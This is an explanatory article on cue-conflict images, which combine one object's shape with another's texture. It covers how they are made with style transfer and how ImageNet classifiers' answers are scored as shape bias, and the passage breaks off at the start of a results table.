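# Cue-conflict images and what they show about shape and texture in image classifiers

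## What is a cue-conflict image, and why test a classifier with one?

A cue-conflict image combines the contours of one kind of object with the surface pattern of another. Researchers use such images to test whether an image classifier relies more on shape or on texture when it names an object. The best-known example shows a cat with the grey, cracked skin of an elephant instead of fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on this image and the two pictures they had made it from. The network's top answer was Indian elephant for a close-up of elephant skin (81.4% probability), tabby cat for an ordinary photograph of the cat (71.1%), and Indian elephant again for the cat in elephant skin (63.9%).

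The network's second and third answers were indri (a lemur) and black swan, in that order, for both the skin alone and the combined image. For the combined image, these two and Indian elephant take up 99.9% of the probability, which leaves 0.1% for everything else on the network's list, including every kind of cat. People who see such pictures nearly always answer "cat".

### Classifiers and cues

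An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label, or class, on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. For most networks in this field, the list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labelled classes, including separate ones for tabby cat and Siamese cat. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, without specifying which property of the picture it should use.

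ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which means that it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Each filter responds to a local arrangement of pixels, such as an edge. Its responses at all positions form a map, and the next layer applies its own filters to the maps. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) used a CNN called VGG-19, whose filters are three pixels wide. Five steps in VGG-19 each halve the width of the maps, so units deep in the network respond to large areas of the picture. To recognize a car, a CNN could combine edges into wheels and wheels into a car, or it could count small surface details without representing the car's outline.

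A cue is a property of the picture, such as shape, texture or colour, that gives evidence about the class. Geirhos and colleagues reserve "feature" for what a network has learned, but much of the other literature also uses it for cues. The silhouette is only the line between the object and the background. Shape is broader and includes all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, even those inside the silhouette, such as the edge of a foreleg in front of the chest.

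Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, which means that measurements of the surface come out the same wherever in the region one takes them. For example, two crops from different parts of an elephant's flank differ pixel by pixel, but they have about the same density of cracks, range of greys and mix of line directions. Gatys and colleagues turned this into a formula that describes a texture by how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions, so the description does not include where anything is.

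Many bottles side by side form a texture in this sense, because any crop wide enough to hold several of them looks much like any other, whereas crops of a single bottle's neck and base have different statistics. Geirhos and colleagues used this for man-made objects, which often have no characteristic surface. Their "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles. Whether something counts as a texture therefore depends on scale, and a texture may be full of small shapes. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," said Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*.

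Other researchers define shape and texture differently. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) count fine surface detail as texture even where it does not repeat, and the form of an object's parts as shape. Some of the later disagreement over which one networks rely on more comes from such differences in definition.

### Why accuracy on photographs leaves the question open

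An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and its fur. A network that relies on outlines and one that relies on fur will both label it correctly, and they may have the same accuracy over thousands of such photographs.

A toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows the same difficulty in a simpler form. Each image contains a star or a moon. Moons have fewer white pixels than stars, and in the training images and ordinary test images the two also tend to appear in different places. At least three rules therefore solve the task: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. Test images of the same kind as the training images can't separate these rules, but a test set with objects of random size makes the pixel-counting rule fail. A simple network trained on the stars and moons had learned to use location. Networks also don't learn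 all the available cues equally well. In experiments from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), two cues each predicted the label perfectly, but after training one was always much easier to read off from the network's internal activity than the other.

Which cue a classifier needs depends on what it has to tell apart. Ge, Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a zebra in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. Texture distinguishes it from a horse, which has much the same shape, while shape distinguishes it from a car painted with zebra stripes. In their experiments, people who saw only an object's shape named it correctly in 90.0% of cases when the researchers expected shape to determine the classes, as with vehicles. They were correct in only 33.1% of cases when the classes were picked for their distinctive textures. People who saw only a few patches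 of surface did somewhat better on those classes, at 40.0%. ImageNet's 1,000 classes presumably include pairs of both sorts, so the list of classes doesn't show which cue the network uses either.

### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

By 2018 the literature contained two hypotheses about how a CNN recognises objects. The common view was the shape hypothesis, in which a CNN combines edges into parts such as wheels and windows, combines the parts into whole objects, and recognises an object by its shape. Geirhos and colleagues proposed the texture hypothesis, in which an object's texture matters more to a CNN than its global shape. One reason they suspected texture was that networks cope badly with noisy images. Robert Geirhos told Quanta Magazine that noise ruins a picture's local structure very quickly but leaves the object's shape more or less intact.

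Evidence that networks can recognise objects from little more than their shape supported the shape hypothesis. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks classified roughly 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% in greyscale and by about another 30% with silhouettes, but was still far above chance. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a test from developmental psychology that had shown that people tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape. They measured whether a network trained on ImageNet treated an object as more similar to one with the same shape in a different colour or one with the same colour in a different shape. The network matched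 by shape in 68% of cases on one set of images and in 97% on another. The competing cue was colour, so the result doesn't show whether the network favours shape over texture.

The evidence for the texture hypothesis was that networks can classify an object without using the arrangement of its parts. Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the texture statistics that VGG-19 computes from ImageNet photographs. The right class was among its five highest-scoring classes 87.7% of the time, against 88.6% for the full network. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that classifies patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the results, ignoring where the patches are. It reached 87.6% on the same measure. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs into textures and tested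 VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, on them. Its accuracy dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize.

Some of these results support the texture hypothesis less directly than they seem to. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain a beak, and Brendel and Bethge report that their network detects flamingos by their beaks. A beak is a small shape, and hardly a region with uniform statistics. The patch network shows that a classifier can solve most of ImageNet without the shape of whole objects, which is mainly a fact about ImageNet and only indirectly one about ResNet-50. This result is also compatible with the case for the shape hypothesis, because networks may be able to use shape when they have to, and texture may be enough for most photographs. Deciding between the hypotheses requires images on which they predict different answers.

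### Why taking a cue away was not enough

An obvious test is to remove one cue and measure how much accuracy drops, and Geirhos and colleagues also did this. They collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background, all of which their four CNNs classified correctly, and made a black silhouette and an edge drawing of each. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the edge drawings.

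This seems to support the texture hypothesis, but the networks may also have failed because they were trained on photographs, and a black blob on a white background is unlike anything in the training set. Even a network that relies on shape might fail on it, because its filters are tuned to contours with shading and detail around them. People, however, have seen plenty of drawings. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

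Accuracy on silhouettes can be interpreted in more than one way. In an earlier study with drawings, Kubilius and colleagues also found that networks were well above chance on silhouettes but less accurate than people, and they took this as evidence that networks represent shape. They suggested that some exposure to cartoons and drawings might fix the remaining errors. If so, the errors reflect unfamiliarity and not the lack of a shape cue.

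A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, so the results look more like photographs than silhouettes do. A cat with elephant skin is still unfamiliar to a network. But it has a contour with detail around it and a surface with natural variation, so it is less obvious that its unfamiliarity should favour either "cat" or "elephant" as the answer.

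### The reasoning of the test

The shape parent of a cue-conflict image is the class that supplied its shape, and the texture parent is the class that supplied its texture. In the opening example, the shape parent is cat and the texture parent is elephant.

1. Both cues are present: the image has the shape of one parent and the texture of the other, and each cue points to its own parent only.
2. Both cues are recognisable: the classifier could name either parent if the other cue did not interfere.
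3. The two cues are about equally strong.
4. So the parent that the classifier names reveals its preference, that is, which cue decides the answer when the two disagree.

A cue-conflict test shows only which cue a classifier prefers. Burgert and colleagues distinguish this preference from reliance, which is how much accuracy the classifier loses on ordinary images when a cue is missing. They argue that a classifier might follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is conspicuous, yet lose little accuracy without it.

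One can check each premise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether the images that Geirhos and colleagues published meet much the same conditions, and conclude that they fall short on all of them. The bottle images illustrate how the two cues might not be separate. If the texture comes from a photograph of many bottles, small bottle outlines can enter the image along with the pattern, so the answer "bottle" may partly reflect shape. One can look for such leakage by comparing a network's results on the combined images with its results on plain silhouettes and edge drawings.

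To ensure recognisability, Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. This doesn't show whether the cat is still recognisable once the elephant skin covers it. To find out, one has to ask people to name the shape and the texture in the finished image. Their answers also help test the premise that the two cues are equally strong. If people can name the texture far more often than the shape, or the reverse, the image itself favours one answer, and a classifier with no preference would appear to have one.

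## How are the standard cue-conflict images made?

The standard set consists of 1,280 images that Geirhos and colleagues published with their study. They made each image by combining two photographs, one of an object and one of a texture, using iterative style transfer. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) presented this algorithm as a way to repaint photographs in the style of well-known artworks. One example shows a riverfront in Tübingen in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. A year earlier, in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), the same researchers proposed using such images in experiments on perception, because an experimenter can vary what a picture shows independently of how it looks.

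The algorithm starts from random noise and changes the pixels little by little until a trained network responds to the new picture in two specified ways. The network's responses at each position should resemble its responses at the same position in the cat photograph, called the content image. A second measure, how strongly the network's filters respond together, is summed over the whole picture and should resemble the same measure for the elephant skin, called the style image.

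### Feature maps

The trained network is VGG-19, the CNN that Gatys and colleagues had used to describe textures. They leave out its final layers, which classify the image, and keep the 16 layers of filters and the five steps that halve the width and height of the maps. They also rescale the network so that each filter's average response is one.

A layer with $N$ filters turns a picture into $N$ feature maps, also called channels, each with $M$ positions. The layer's responses form a table $F$ with a row for each filter and a column for each position, so $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the first layer has 64 filters and 50,176 positions. The layer conv4_2, the second one in the network's fourth block, has 512 filters but only 784 positions, because the network has by then halved the maps' width and height three times, to 28 by 28.

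### The content loss

A loss is a number that measures how far the picture still is from its target. For the content loss, the target is the table of responses $P$ that the object photograph produces in one layer:

$$L_{content} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik}-P_{ik}\right)^2$$

The formula compares the two pictures position by position. If the cat's ear is at the top left of the photograph, the loss is low only when the new picture has something similar there.

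The choice of layer determines how closely the generated image must match the photograph. Gatys and colleagues tried both conv2_2 and conv4_2 on the same photograph and painting. With conv2_2, much of the photograph's fine detail remained, and the paint texture looked merely blended over the top. With conv4_2, the edges and colours changed to suit the painting while the scene remained recognisable, so they used that layer for their main results.

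This formula has no term for contours. The content loss preserves whatever conv4_2 responds to, which includes the arrangement of an object's parts and may include some of its markings. "Shape" in a cue-conflict image is therefore an approximation, and Kim and colleagues object to defining it by a network's internal features rather than by human perception.

### The Gram matrix and the style loss

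For the style loss, Gatys and colleagues use their position-free description of a texture. It is called the Gram matrix, and it is a table with one entry for every pair of filters in a layer:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Each entry is the product of two filters' responses at each position, summed over all positions. Suppose a layer has only two filters and three positions, with responses (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). The entry for the first filter with itself is 1×1 + 0×0 + 2×2 = 5. The entry for the two filters together is 1×0 + 0×3 + 2×1 = 2, and the entry for the second filter with itself is 0×0 + 3×3 + 1×1 = 10.

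Moving the last position to the front changes the responses to (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3). The entries are still 5, 2 and 10, because they sum the same products in a different order. This holds for any rearrangement that moves both filters' responses together. But the content loss between the two versions is 10, because the responses at every position have changed.

The Gram matrix does record which responses occur together. If we rearrange only the second filter's responses, to (0, 1, 3), the entries 5 and 10 stay the same, but the shared entry rises from 2 to 6. If one filter responded to cracks and the other to light grey, the shared entry would measure how strongly cracks and light grey occur together.

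Small-scale arrangement also survives, because each position in a deep layer corresponds to a sizeable patch of the picture, so shuffling positions in the feature map is not the same as shuffling pixels. When Gatys and colleagues matched Gram matrices in higher layers too, the pictures preserved larger local structures. For elephant skin these may be networks of cracks, but for a photograph of many clocks they can include pieces of dial, which is one way shape can get into the texture.

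The style loss compares the Gram matrix $G$ of the new picture with the Gram matrix $A$ of the texture photograph. In each layer $l$, the difference is

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}^l-A_{ij}^l\right)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{style}=\sum_l w_lE_l$$

In the toy layer, rearranging both filters together gives a difference of 0. If the shared entry is 6 instead of 2, the difference is 32/144, or about 0.22. The shared entry counts twice because the table lists each pair of filters in both orders. Gatys and colleagues add up this difference over five layers (conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1), each with a weight $w_l$ of one fifth. The lower layers contribute fine grain and the higher ones larger motifs.

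The Gram matrices also transfer colour. Gatys and colleagues, describing the method in 2015, observed that pictures built from these statistics alone reproduce the original's general appearance "in terms of colour and localised structures". This is why the cat in elephant skin is grey. If a network classifies it as an elephant, the grey colour may have contributed along with the cracks, so "texture" in the standard set in practice means texture plus colour.

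### Changing the pixels

The algorithm adds the two losses, with a weight for each:

$$L_{total} = \alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$$

Ordinary training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the network. Style transfer keeps the network fixed and adjusts the picture. One round goes as follows:

1. The network processes the current picture, and the program calculates both losses.
2. Working backwards through the layers, the program calculates how the total loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker in each colour.
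3. An optimisation routine called L-BFGS changes all the pixels at once in a direction that lowers the loss.

The rounds continue until a stopping rule applies, for example that the loss has almost stopped falling. Usually no picture matches both targets fully, so the result is a compromise that depends on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. At a ratio of 0.0001, Gatys and colleagues got the style image's texture with hardly any of the photograph left. At 0.1, the photograph was clear but only lightly stylised. For the artworks, they used ratios between 0.0005 and 0.005. The style loss has a large divisor and the content loss has none, so these small ratios don't mean that the content has little influence.

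Kim and colleagues complain that style transfer offers no explicit control over how much each cue contributes. The adjustable ratio doesn't provide this control because it balances two losses, and a loss doesn't measure how easily anyone can recognise the cat or the elephant. The same setting may leave the shape clear in one pair and obscure it in another. Gatys and colleagues recommend adjusting the ratio for each pair until the result looks good. This works for art, but in a test set it would mean the experimenter sets the strength of each cue by eye. Geirhos and colleagues say they generated their images automatically from randomly selected pairs, and acknowledge that a substantial fraction seemed hard for both people and CNNs to recognise.

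When Gatys and colleagues started from the content image or the style image instead of noise, the result shifted only slightly towards that image's layout. But starting from noise can produce any number of different pictures from the same two photographs.

The method can leave faint noise in the finished pictures that resembles the network's own filters. Gatys and colleagues find this noise more noticeable when both sources are photographs, as they are for cue-conflict images. The method is also slow. In 2016, a picture of about 512 by 512 pixels took up to an hour on one graphics card. At that rate, 1,280 pictures would take up to 53 days. Geirhos and colleagues switched to a faster kind of style transfer to make Stylized-ImageNet, a repainted version of all of ImageNet that they used for training.

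Another concern is that the images are not independent of the models researchers test on them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that style transfer relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained CNN. VGG-19 is a deeper version of VGG-16, one of the four networks in the original experiment. A pattern that reproduces VGG-19's statistics may give such a network more evidence than it gives a person.

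### Why the texture covers the background

In the finished image, elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, because the sum in the Gram matrix includes every position, whether object or background. The texture photograph shows skin from edge to edge. If the cat filled 40% of the new picture and the filters didn't respond to the blank remainder, skin on the cat alone would produce only about 40% of each target entry. Spreading the pattern over the whole picture is the obvious way to make up the rest.

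The formula for the pixel changes leads to the same conclusion. Where a filter is active, the style loss in one layer changes with its response at position $k$ by

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial F_{ik}} = \frac{1}{N^2M^2}\sum_j\left(G_{ij}-A_{ij}\right)F_{jk}$$

The bracket, which measures how far the picture's statistics are from the target, is the same for every position. Only the current responses $F_{jk}$ vary with position, and in a picture that starts as noise they are similar everywhere. The style loss therefore builds up the pattern across the whole picture.

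The content loss partly counteracts this, because its target includes the response to a plain white area. But it applies only to conv4_2, which has a coarse grid of 28 by 28 positions, and it leaves considerable freedom for fine detail. The cat remains only as a set of contours within a continuous field of skin. In a control experiment with a different method, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white.

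### The source photographs

The set covers 16 everyday classes. Five are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are other objects (bottle, chair, clock, knife, oven and keyboard). Each class groups several of ImageNet's narrower labels, so "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" both count as cat.

Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs for each class, 160 in all, each showing a single object on a white background. They searched Google for the class name plus "white background" among images free to reuse and modify. When this produced too few, they took photographs from ImageNet and whitened the background by hand if necessary. Without a plain background, the content loss would also preserve surroundings such as the grass behind a dog or the road under a truck.

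They also collected three texture images per class, 48 in all, by searching for the class name plus "texture". The animal textures are typically close-ups of skin or fur that fill the frame, while the textures for man-made objects show many of the objects side by side. For example, one bottle texture is cropped from a photograph of liquor bottles, and one clock texture from a photograph of clocks on sale in a Hong Kong shop.

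Eleven of the 16 classes are man-made, so the texture comes from a man-made object in 11 of every 16 images. In many of these, the "texture" is a crowd of small objects. The cat in elephant skin is a cleaner example than usual because skin is a surface texture.

AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, had to classify every source photograph correctly. Geirhos and colleagues replaced any photograph that one of the four networks got wrong. People also recognised almost all of the photographs.

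However, this requirement is stricter for texture than for shape. A close-up of elephant skin contains no elephant outline, so a correct answer shows that the texture is enough. But a photograph of a cat contains fur as well as an outline, so a correct answer doesn't show that the outline alone would have been enough. The networks did poorly on silhouettes of the same objects, which suggests that it often wasn't, although the unfamiliar look of silhouettes may be part of the reason. The selection also doesn't guarantee anything about other networks, including the many newer ones that researchers have since tested on the set.

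### From 7,680 possible pairs to 1,200 conflicts

Pairing each of the 160 object photographs with each of the 48 textures would give 7,680 images. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280, a sixth of them, so that one person could see the whole set in a single session. At 2.2 seconds per image, that takes 47 minutes, whereas all 7,680 would take nearly five hours.

Each combination of a shape class and a texture class has five images, made from photographs chosen at random within the classes. The analysis excludes the 80 images that combine a class with itself, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, because their shape and texture cues don't conflict.

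| Item | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Object photographs | 16 classes × 10 | 160 |
| Texture photographs | 16 classes × 3 | 48 |
| Possible images | 160 × 48 | 7,680 |
| Images made | 16 shape classes × 16 texture classes × 5 | 1,280 |
| Images with the same class for both cues | 16 × 5 | 80 |
| Real conflicts | 240 ordered pairs of classes × 5 | 1,200 |

The pairs are ordered because a cat with elephant skin and an elephant with cat fur are different tests. Each class supplies the shape in 75 conflict images and the texture in another 75, so a network that labelled every image "cat" would score as many shape matches as texture matches.

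The 1,200 conflicts share source photographs, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. With three textures per class, the five images for a pair must reuse at least one texture. On average, a texture photograph appears in 25 conflicts and an object photograph in 7.5. Kim and colleagues note that some sources recur more often than others. If one of the three clock textures is unusually hard to recognise, the texture cue is weaker in about a third of the images with a clock texture.

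### Using the files or building a similar set

A cue-conflict image has two labels, one for each parent, whereas an ordinary test photograph has one correct label. The public catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, provides the set as 1,280 records. Each record contains the image, its file name, a shape label and a texture label from the 16 classes, and a list of ImageNet labels for each parent. The lists are for networks that classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

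TensorFlow's catalogue includes all 80 same-class images, with a note that most of the original evaluations ignore them. Anyone who uses the records has to remove these images first by dropping every record whose two labels agree. A program that requests one label per image receives the shape label. An "accuracy" calculated from that label counts only shape answers as correct, so "elephant" for the elephant-skinned cat is marked wrong, just as "truck" would be.

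Two software packages run the test automatically. According to documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the toolbox modelvshuman includes the images among 17 datasets for which people's answers are also available, and downloads them when a user first evaluates a model. MMPretrain, as described in its *Shape Bias Tool Usage*, reads the images from a folder with one subfolder per class. It enlarges each image until the shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224-pixel square, which discards almost a quarter of the area. Hermann and colleagues gave their networks the full images. Cropping can remove part of an object's outline but leaves plenty of texture, so the two procedures may give slightly different results.

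Training a network on the images requires more care, because many of them share source photographs. A random split would put the same patch of elephant skin in both the training and the test images, and the network could memorise the patch. Hermann and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole source photographs, one object and one texture per class at a time. This removes about 40% of the cue-conflict images from the training data, because an image is excluded if either of its source photographs is held out.

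Building a similar set for other classes requires object photographs on a plain background, texture photographs that fill the frame, and a record of both sources for every finished image. It makes sense to check the photographs with the networks to be tested, and to test shape alone, for instance with silhouettes. The style image should be the same size as the content image, as in Gatys and colleagues' procedure, so that the network processes both at a comparable scale.

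Code for the losses is easy to find, but the settings don't carry over from one version to another. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook with working code, divides each Gram matrix by the number of values in the layer's feature maps and then averages the squared differences. This makes the style loss 1,024 times smaller than in Gatys and colleagues' formula for a layer with 64 filters, and 65,536 times smaller for one with 512. For the content loss, the textbook again averages the squared differences, where Gatys and colleagues take half their sum. This makes the content loss about 200,000 times smaller for conv4_2, which has 512 filters and 784 positions. Because the two losses shrink by different factors, a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ copied from the 2016 paper into this code would give a different balance between shape and texture. The textbook also adds a third loss, for differences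 between neighbouring pixels, which smooths out some of the noise.

The image set grows quickly with the number of classes. With $K$ classes and five images per ordered pair, there are $5K(K-1)$ conflict images, so ten classes need 450 images and 30 classes need 4,350. At 2.2 seconds per image, the larger set would take a participant about two hours and 40 minutes.

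## How are a classifier's answers turned into a score?

A network trained on ImageNet outputs 1,000 probabilities for each cue-conflict image, but the published result for a whole set of images is usually a single percentage, the shape bias. To calculate it, researchers convert each image's probabilities into one of 16 class names and check whether that class matches the image's shape, its texture or neither. They then combine the counts over all images.

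### From 1,000 labels to 16 classes

People can't pick from ImageNet's 1,000 labels in a second and a half, and most don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds. Experiments that compare people with networks therefore use 16 everyday classes, and the networks' answers must be converted to these classes. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) worked out the conversion in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, which compared the two on distorted photographs. They assigned ImageNet's labels to the 91 everyday categories of Microsoft COCO, another image collection, with the help of WordNet, a database of English that records which things are kinds of other things. The label "German shepherd", for example, goes into the dog category. They then kept 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough images.

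ImageNet's labels are at the bottom of WordNet's hierarchy, as *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) explains, so no label includes another. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues count 227 labels in the 16 groups. The conversion ignores the probabilities of the other 773 labels.

For the image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gives 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri and 9.6% to black swan. The indri's share is not counted because none of the groups includes lemurs, and the black swan's share counts towards bird. The answer is "elephant" because of the 63.9% for Indian elephant.

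### Sum, average or largest probability

In less clear cases, the answer depends on how one combines the probabilities within a group. Geirhos and colleagues added them up in the 2018 comparison, and Hermann and colleagues did the same for cue-conflict images. The 2021 study averaged them. A third option is to take the largest probability in each group, which gives the same answer as going down the network's ranking until a label from one of the 16 groups appears.

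This can matter a lot. In an invented example, an image has the shape of a knife and the texture of a dog, and the dog group has 100 labels, the knife group one and the car group three.

| Class | Labels | Sum | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (texture parent) | 100 | 45% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Knife (shape parent) | 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Car (neither) | 3 | 27% | 25% | 9% |

For the same output, summing each category's probabilities gives "dog", which counts as a texture match. Averaging them gives "knife", a shape match, and taking the largest probability gives "car", which matches neither the texture nor the shape.

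Geirhos and colleagues argue in the 2021 study that averaging is the optimal rule when all 16 classes are equally likely in the test. The argument uses Bayes' rule. Write $p(k\mid x)$ for the network's probability of label $k$ given image $x$. If all labels are about equally common in training, this probability is proportional to $p(x\mid k)$, which is how likely such an image is under that label. A class $c$ with $n_c$ equally common labels produces the image with the average of these likelihoods. Giving each class the same prior probability of 1/16 then leads to

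$$p(c\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k\in c}p(k\mid x)$$

The sum lacks the factor $1/n_c$, so it weights a class with 100 labels as if it were 100 times as common as a class with one. This is roughly right for ImageNet, which has far more photographs of dogs than of any single-label class, but wrong for a test set in which every class is equally common. If a network spread its probability evenly over all labels, its answer would be "dog" under the sum, but all 16 classes would tie under the average.

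Something like this may have happened in the 2018 comparison, which used sums. The network ResNet-152 tended to answer "dog" or "bird" for pictures with phase noise, a kind of distortion. But it answered "bottle" almost every time for pictures with strong pixel noise, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that class frequencies don't fully explain such biases. On the standard set, a bias toward "dog" would mostly add answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, because most of the cue-conflict images don't involve dogs.

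One could also retrain the network's last layer to give 16 answers directly. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this because any training involves choices that could bias the result, and in one small network, ShuffleNet, the last layer holds more than half of the adjustable parameters. Networks trained without labels need a new final classifier anyway, and the choice of classifier affects the score. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet that had learned to tell how far a picture was rotated. Its shape bias was 51.1% with a single-layer classifier and 47.0% with a three-layer one. They call a network shape-biased above 50% and texture-biased below it, so this network counts as shape-biased with the first classifier and texture-biased with the second.

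### Shape match, texture match and shape bias

Once an image has a class name, scoring it is simple. If the cat in elephant skin gets the answer "cat", this is a shape match. "Elephant" is a texture match, and any of the other 14 classes is a third-class answer. Let $N$ be the number of conflict images (1,200 in the standard set), and let $n_s$ and $n_t$ be the numbers of answers that name the shape parent and the texture parent. Then

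$$\text{shape match}=\frac{n_s}{N},\qquad \text{texture match}=\frac{n_t}{N},\qquad \text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Some papers report texture bias instead, which is 100% minus the shape bias.

Hermann and colleagues report a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4% for their baseline ResNet-50. In numbers of images, that is about 140 shape answers and 581 texture answers. The shape bias is

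$$\frac{11.7}{11.7+48.4}=\frac{11.7}{60.1}\approx 19.5\%$$

For the remaining 39.9%, or about 479 images, the network chose neither the shape class nor the texture class, and the ratio leaves these images out. A shape bias of 19.5% therefore means that the network went by shape in about 12% of all the images, not in a fifth of them.

Leaving these images out is reasonable because an answer that fits neither parent doesn't show directly which of the two cues won. The ratio measures only how often the network's answer matches the shape parent when it matches one of the two. In the original cue-conflict study, Geirhos and colleagues also plotted the share of images on which the answer matched either parent, next to the shape bias. But the excluded images differ from network to network, so two networks' scores may come from rather different parts of the set.

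A program that picks one of the 16 classes at random would get a shape match and a texture match of 6.25% each, and therefore a shape bias of 50%. A score near 50% therefore doesn't show by itself whether a network uses both cues equally or uses neither.

### How the ratio can rise without more shape answers

The shape bias depends only on the ratio of the shape match to the texture match, so halving the texture match raises it exactly as much as doubling the shape match. The rows below illustrate this with several of Hermann and colleagues' networks. They belong to three separate comparisons, each starting with an ordinary network. The third-class column gives the share of answers that match neither the shape nor the texture.

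| Network and training | Shape match | Texture match | Third-class answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, baseline | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-50, Sobel filtering | 12.8% | 38.9% | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| ResNet-50, added noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained on rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |
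| AlexNet, trained on labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% |
| AlexNet, trained by the Exemplar method | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% |

Sobel filtering, which turns a picture into a map of its edges, was applied here to half of the training images. The shape bias rose by 5.3 percentage points, mostly because the network became worse at naming the texture parent and usually named something else instead. It gave only about 13 more shape answers than the baseline, but 114 fewer texture answers. If the shape match had stayed at 11.7% and only the texture match had fallen, the shape bias would still have reached 23.1%.

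Training with added noise led to almost the same texture match as Sobel filtering, but it raised the shape match to 17.2%, so in this case a higher ratio does come with considerably more shape answers. The rotation-trained ResNet-50 has a slightly higher shape bias than the noise-trained one, even though its shape match is only 14.2%.

The ratio can also stay almost the same when shape and texture answers both fall. The Exemplar method trains a network to group altered copies of the same picture together. With it, AlexNet's shape answers and texture answers each fell by more than a quarter, but its shape bias moved by only 0.1 points. Shape matches and shape bias can also rank two networks differently. ResNet-50 had slightly more shape matches when trained with BigBiGAN than with SimCLR, two other methods that train without labels (17.7% against 17.3%), but its shape bias was lower (31.9%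 against 37.0%).

Kim and colleagues make the same objection using two hypothetical models. The first model's answer matches the shape parent in 8% of images and the texture parent in 2%, while the second's matches them in 80% and 20%. Both models have a shape bias of 80%, although the first model's answer matches neither parent in 90% of images.

The first model's score is also less certain. On 1,200 images, it would be based on only 120 answers. Its margin of error would be about seven percentage points, compared with about two for the second model. The real margins are probably wider, because many of the images share source photographs.

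Reporting the shape match and texture match alongside the ratio solves most of this. But the shape match still doesn't measure only how well a network can use shape, because the two cues compete for a single answer. A network that becomes less sensitive to texture could give more shape answers without getting any better at recognising shapes.

### How the set of allowed answers changes the score

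Converting to 16 classes also restricts the network's answers, which Kim and colleagues consider a distortion. In their example, a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, the network gets credit for recognising a cat, even though its first choice was "rabbit".

Suppose an image has the shape of a dog and the texture of an elephant, and a classifier ranks "rabbit" first, followed by "cat", "dog" and "elephant". If all 1,000 labels are allowed, its answer is "rabbit". If only the 16 classes are allowed, its answer is "cat", because rabbits aren't among them. Both are third-class answers, meaning they match neither the shape nor the texture. If only "dog" and "elephant" are allowed, its answer is "dog", which matches the shape. This last rule excludes third-class answers, so shape match and shape bias are the same number.

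Kim and colleagues report the following accuracies on the standard set, averaged over the CNNs they tested. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Allowed answers | Shape match | Texture match | Third-class answers | Implied shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
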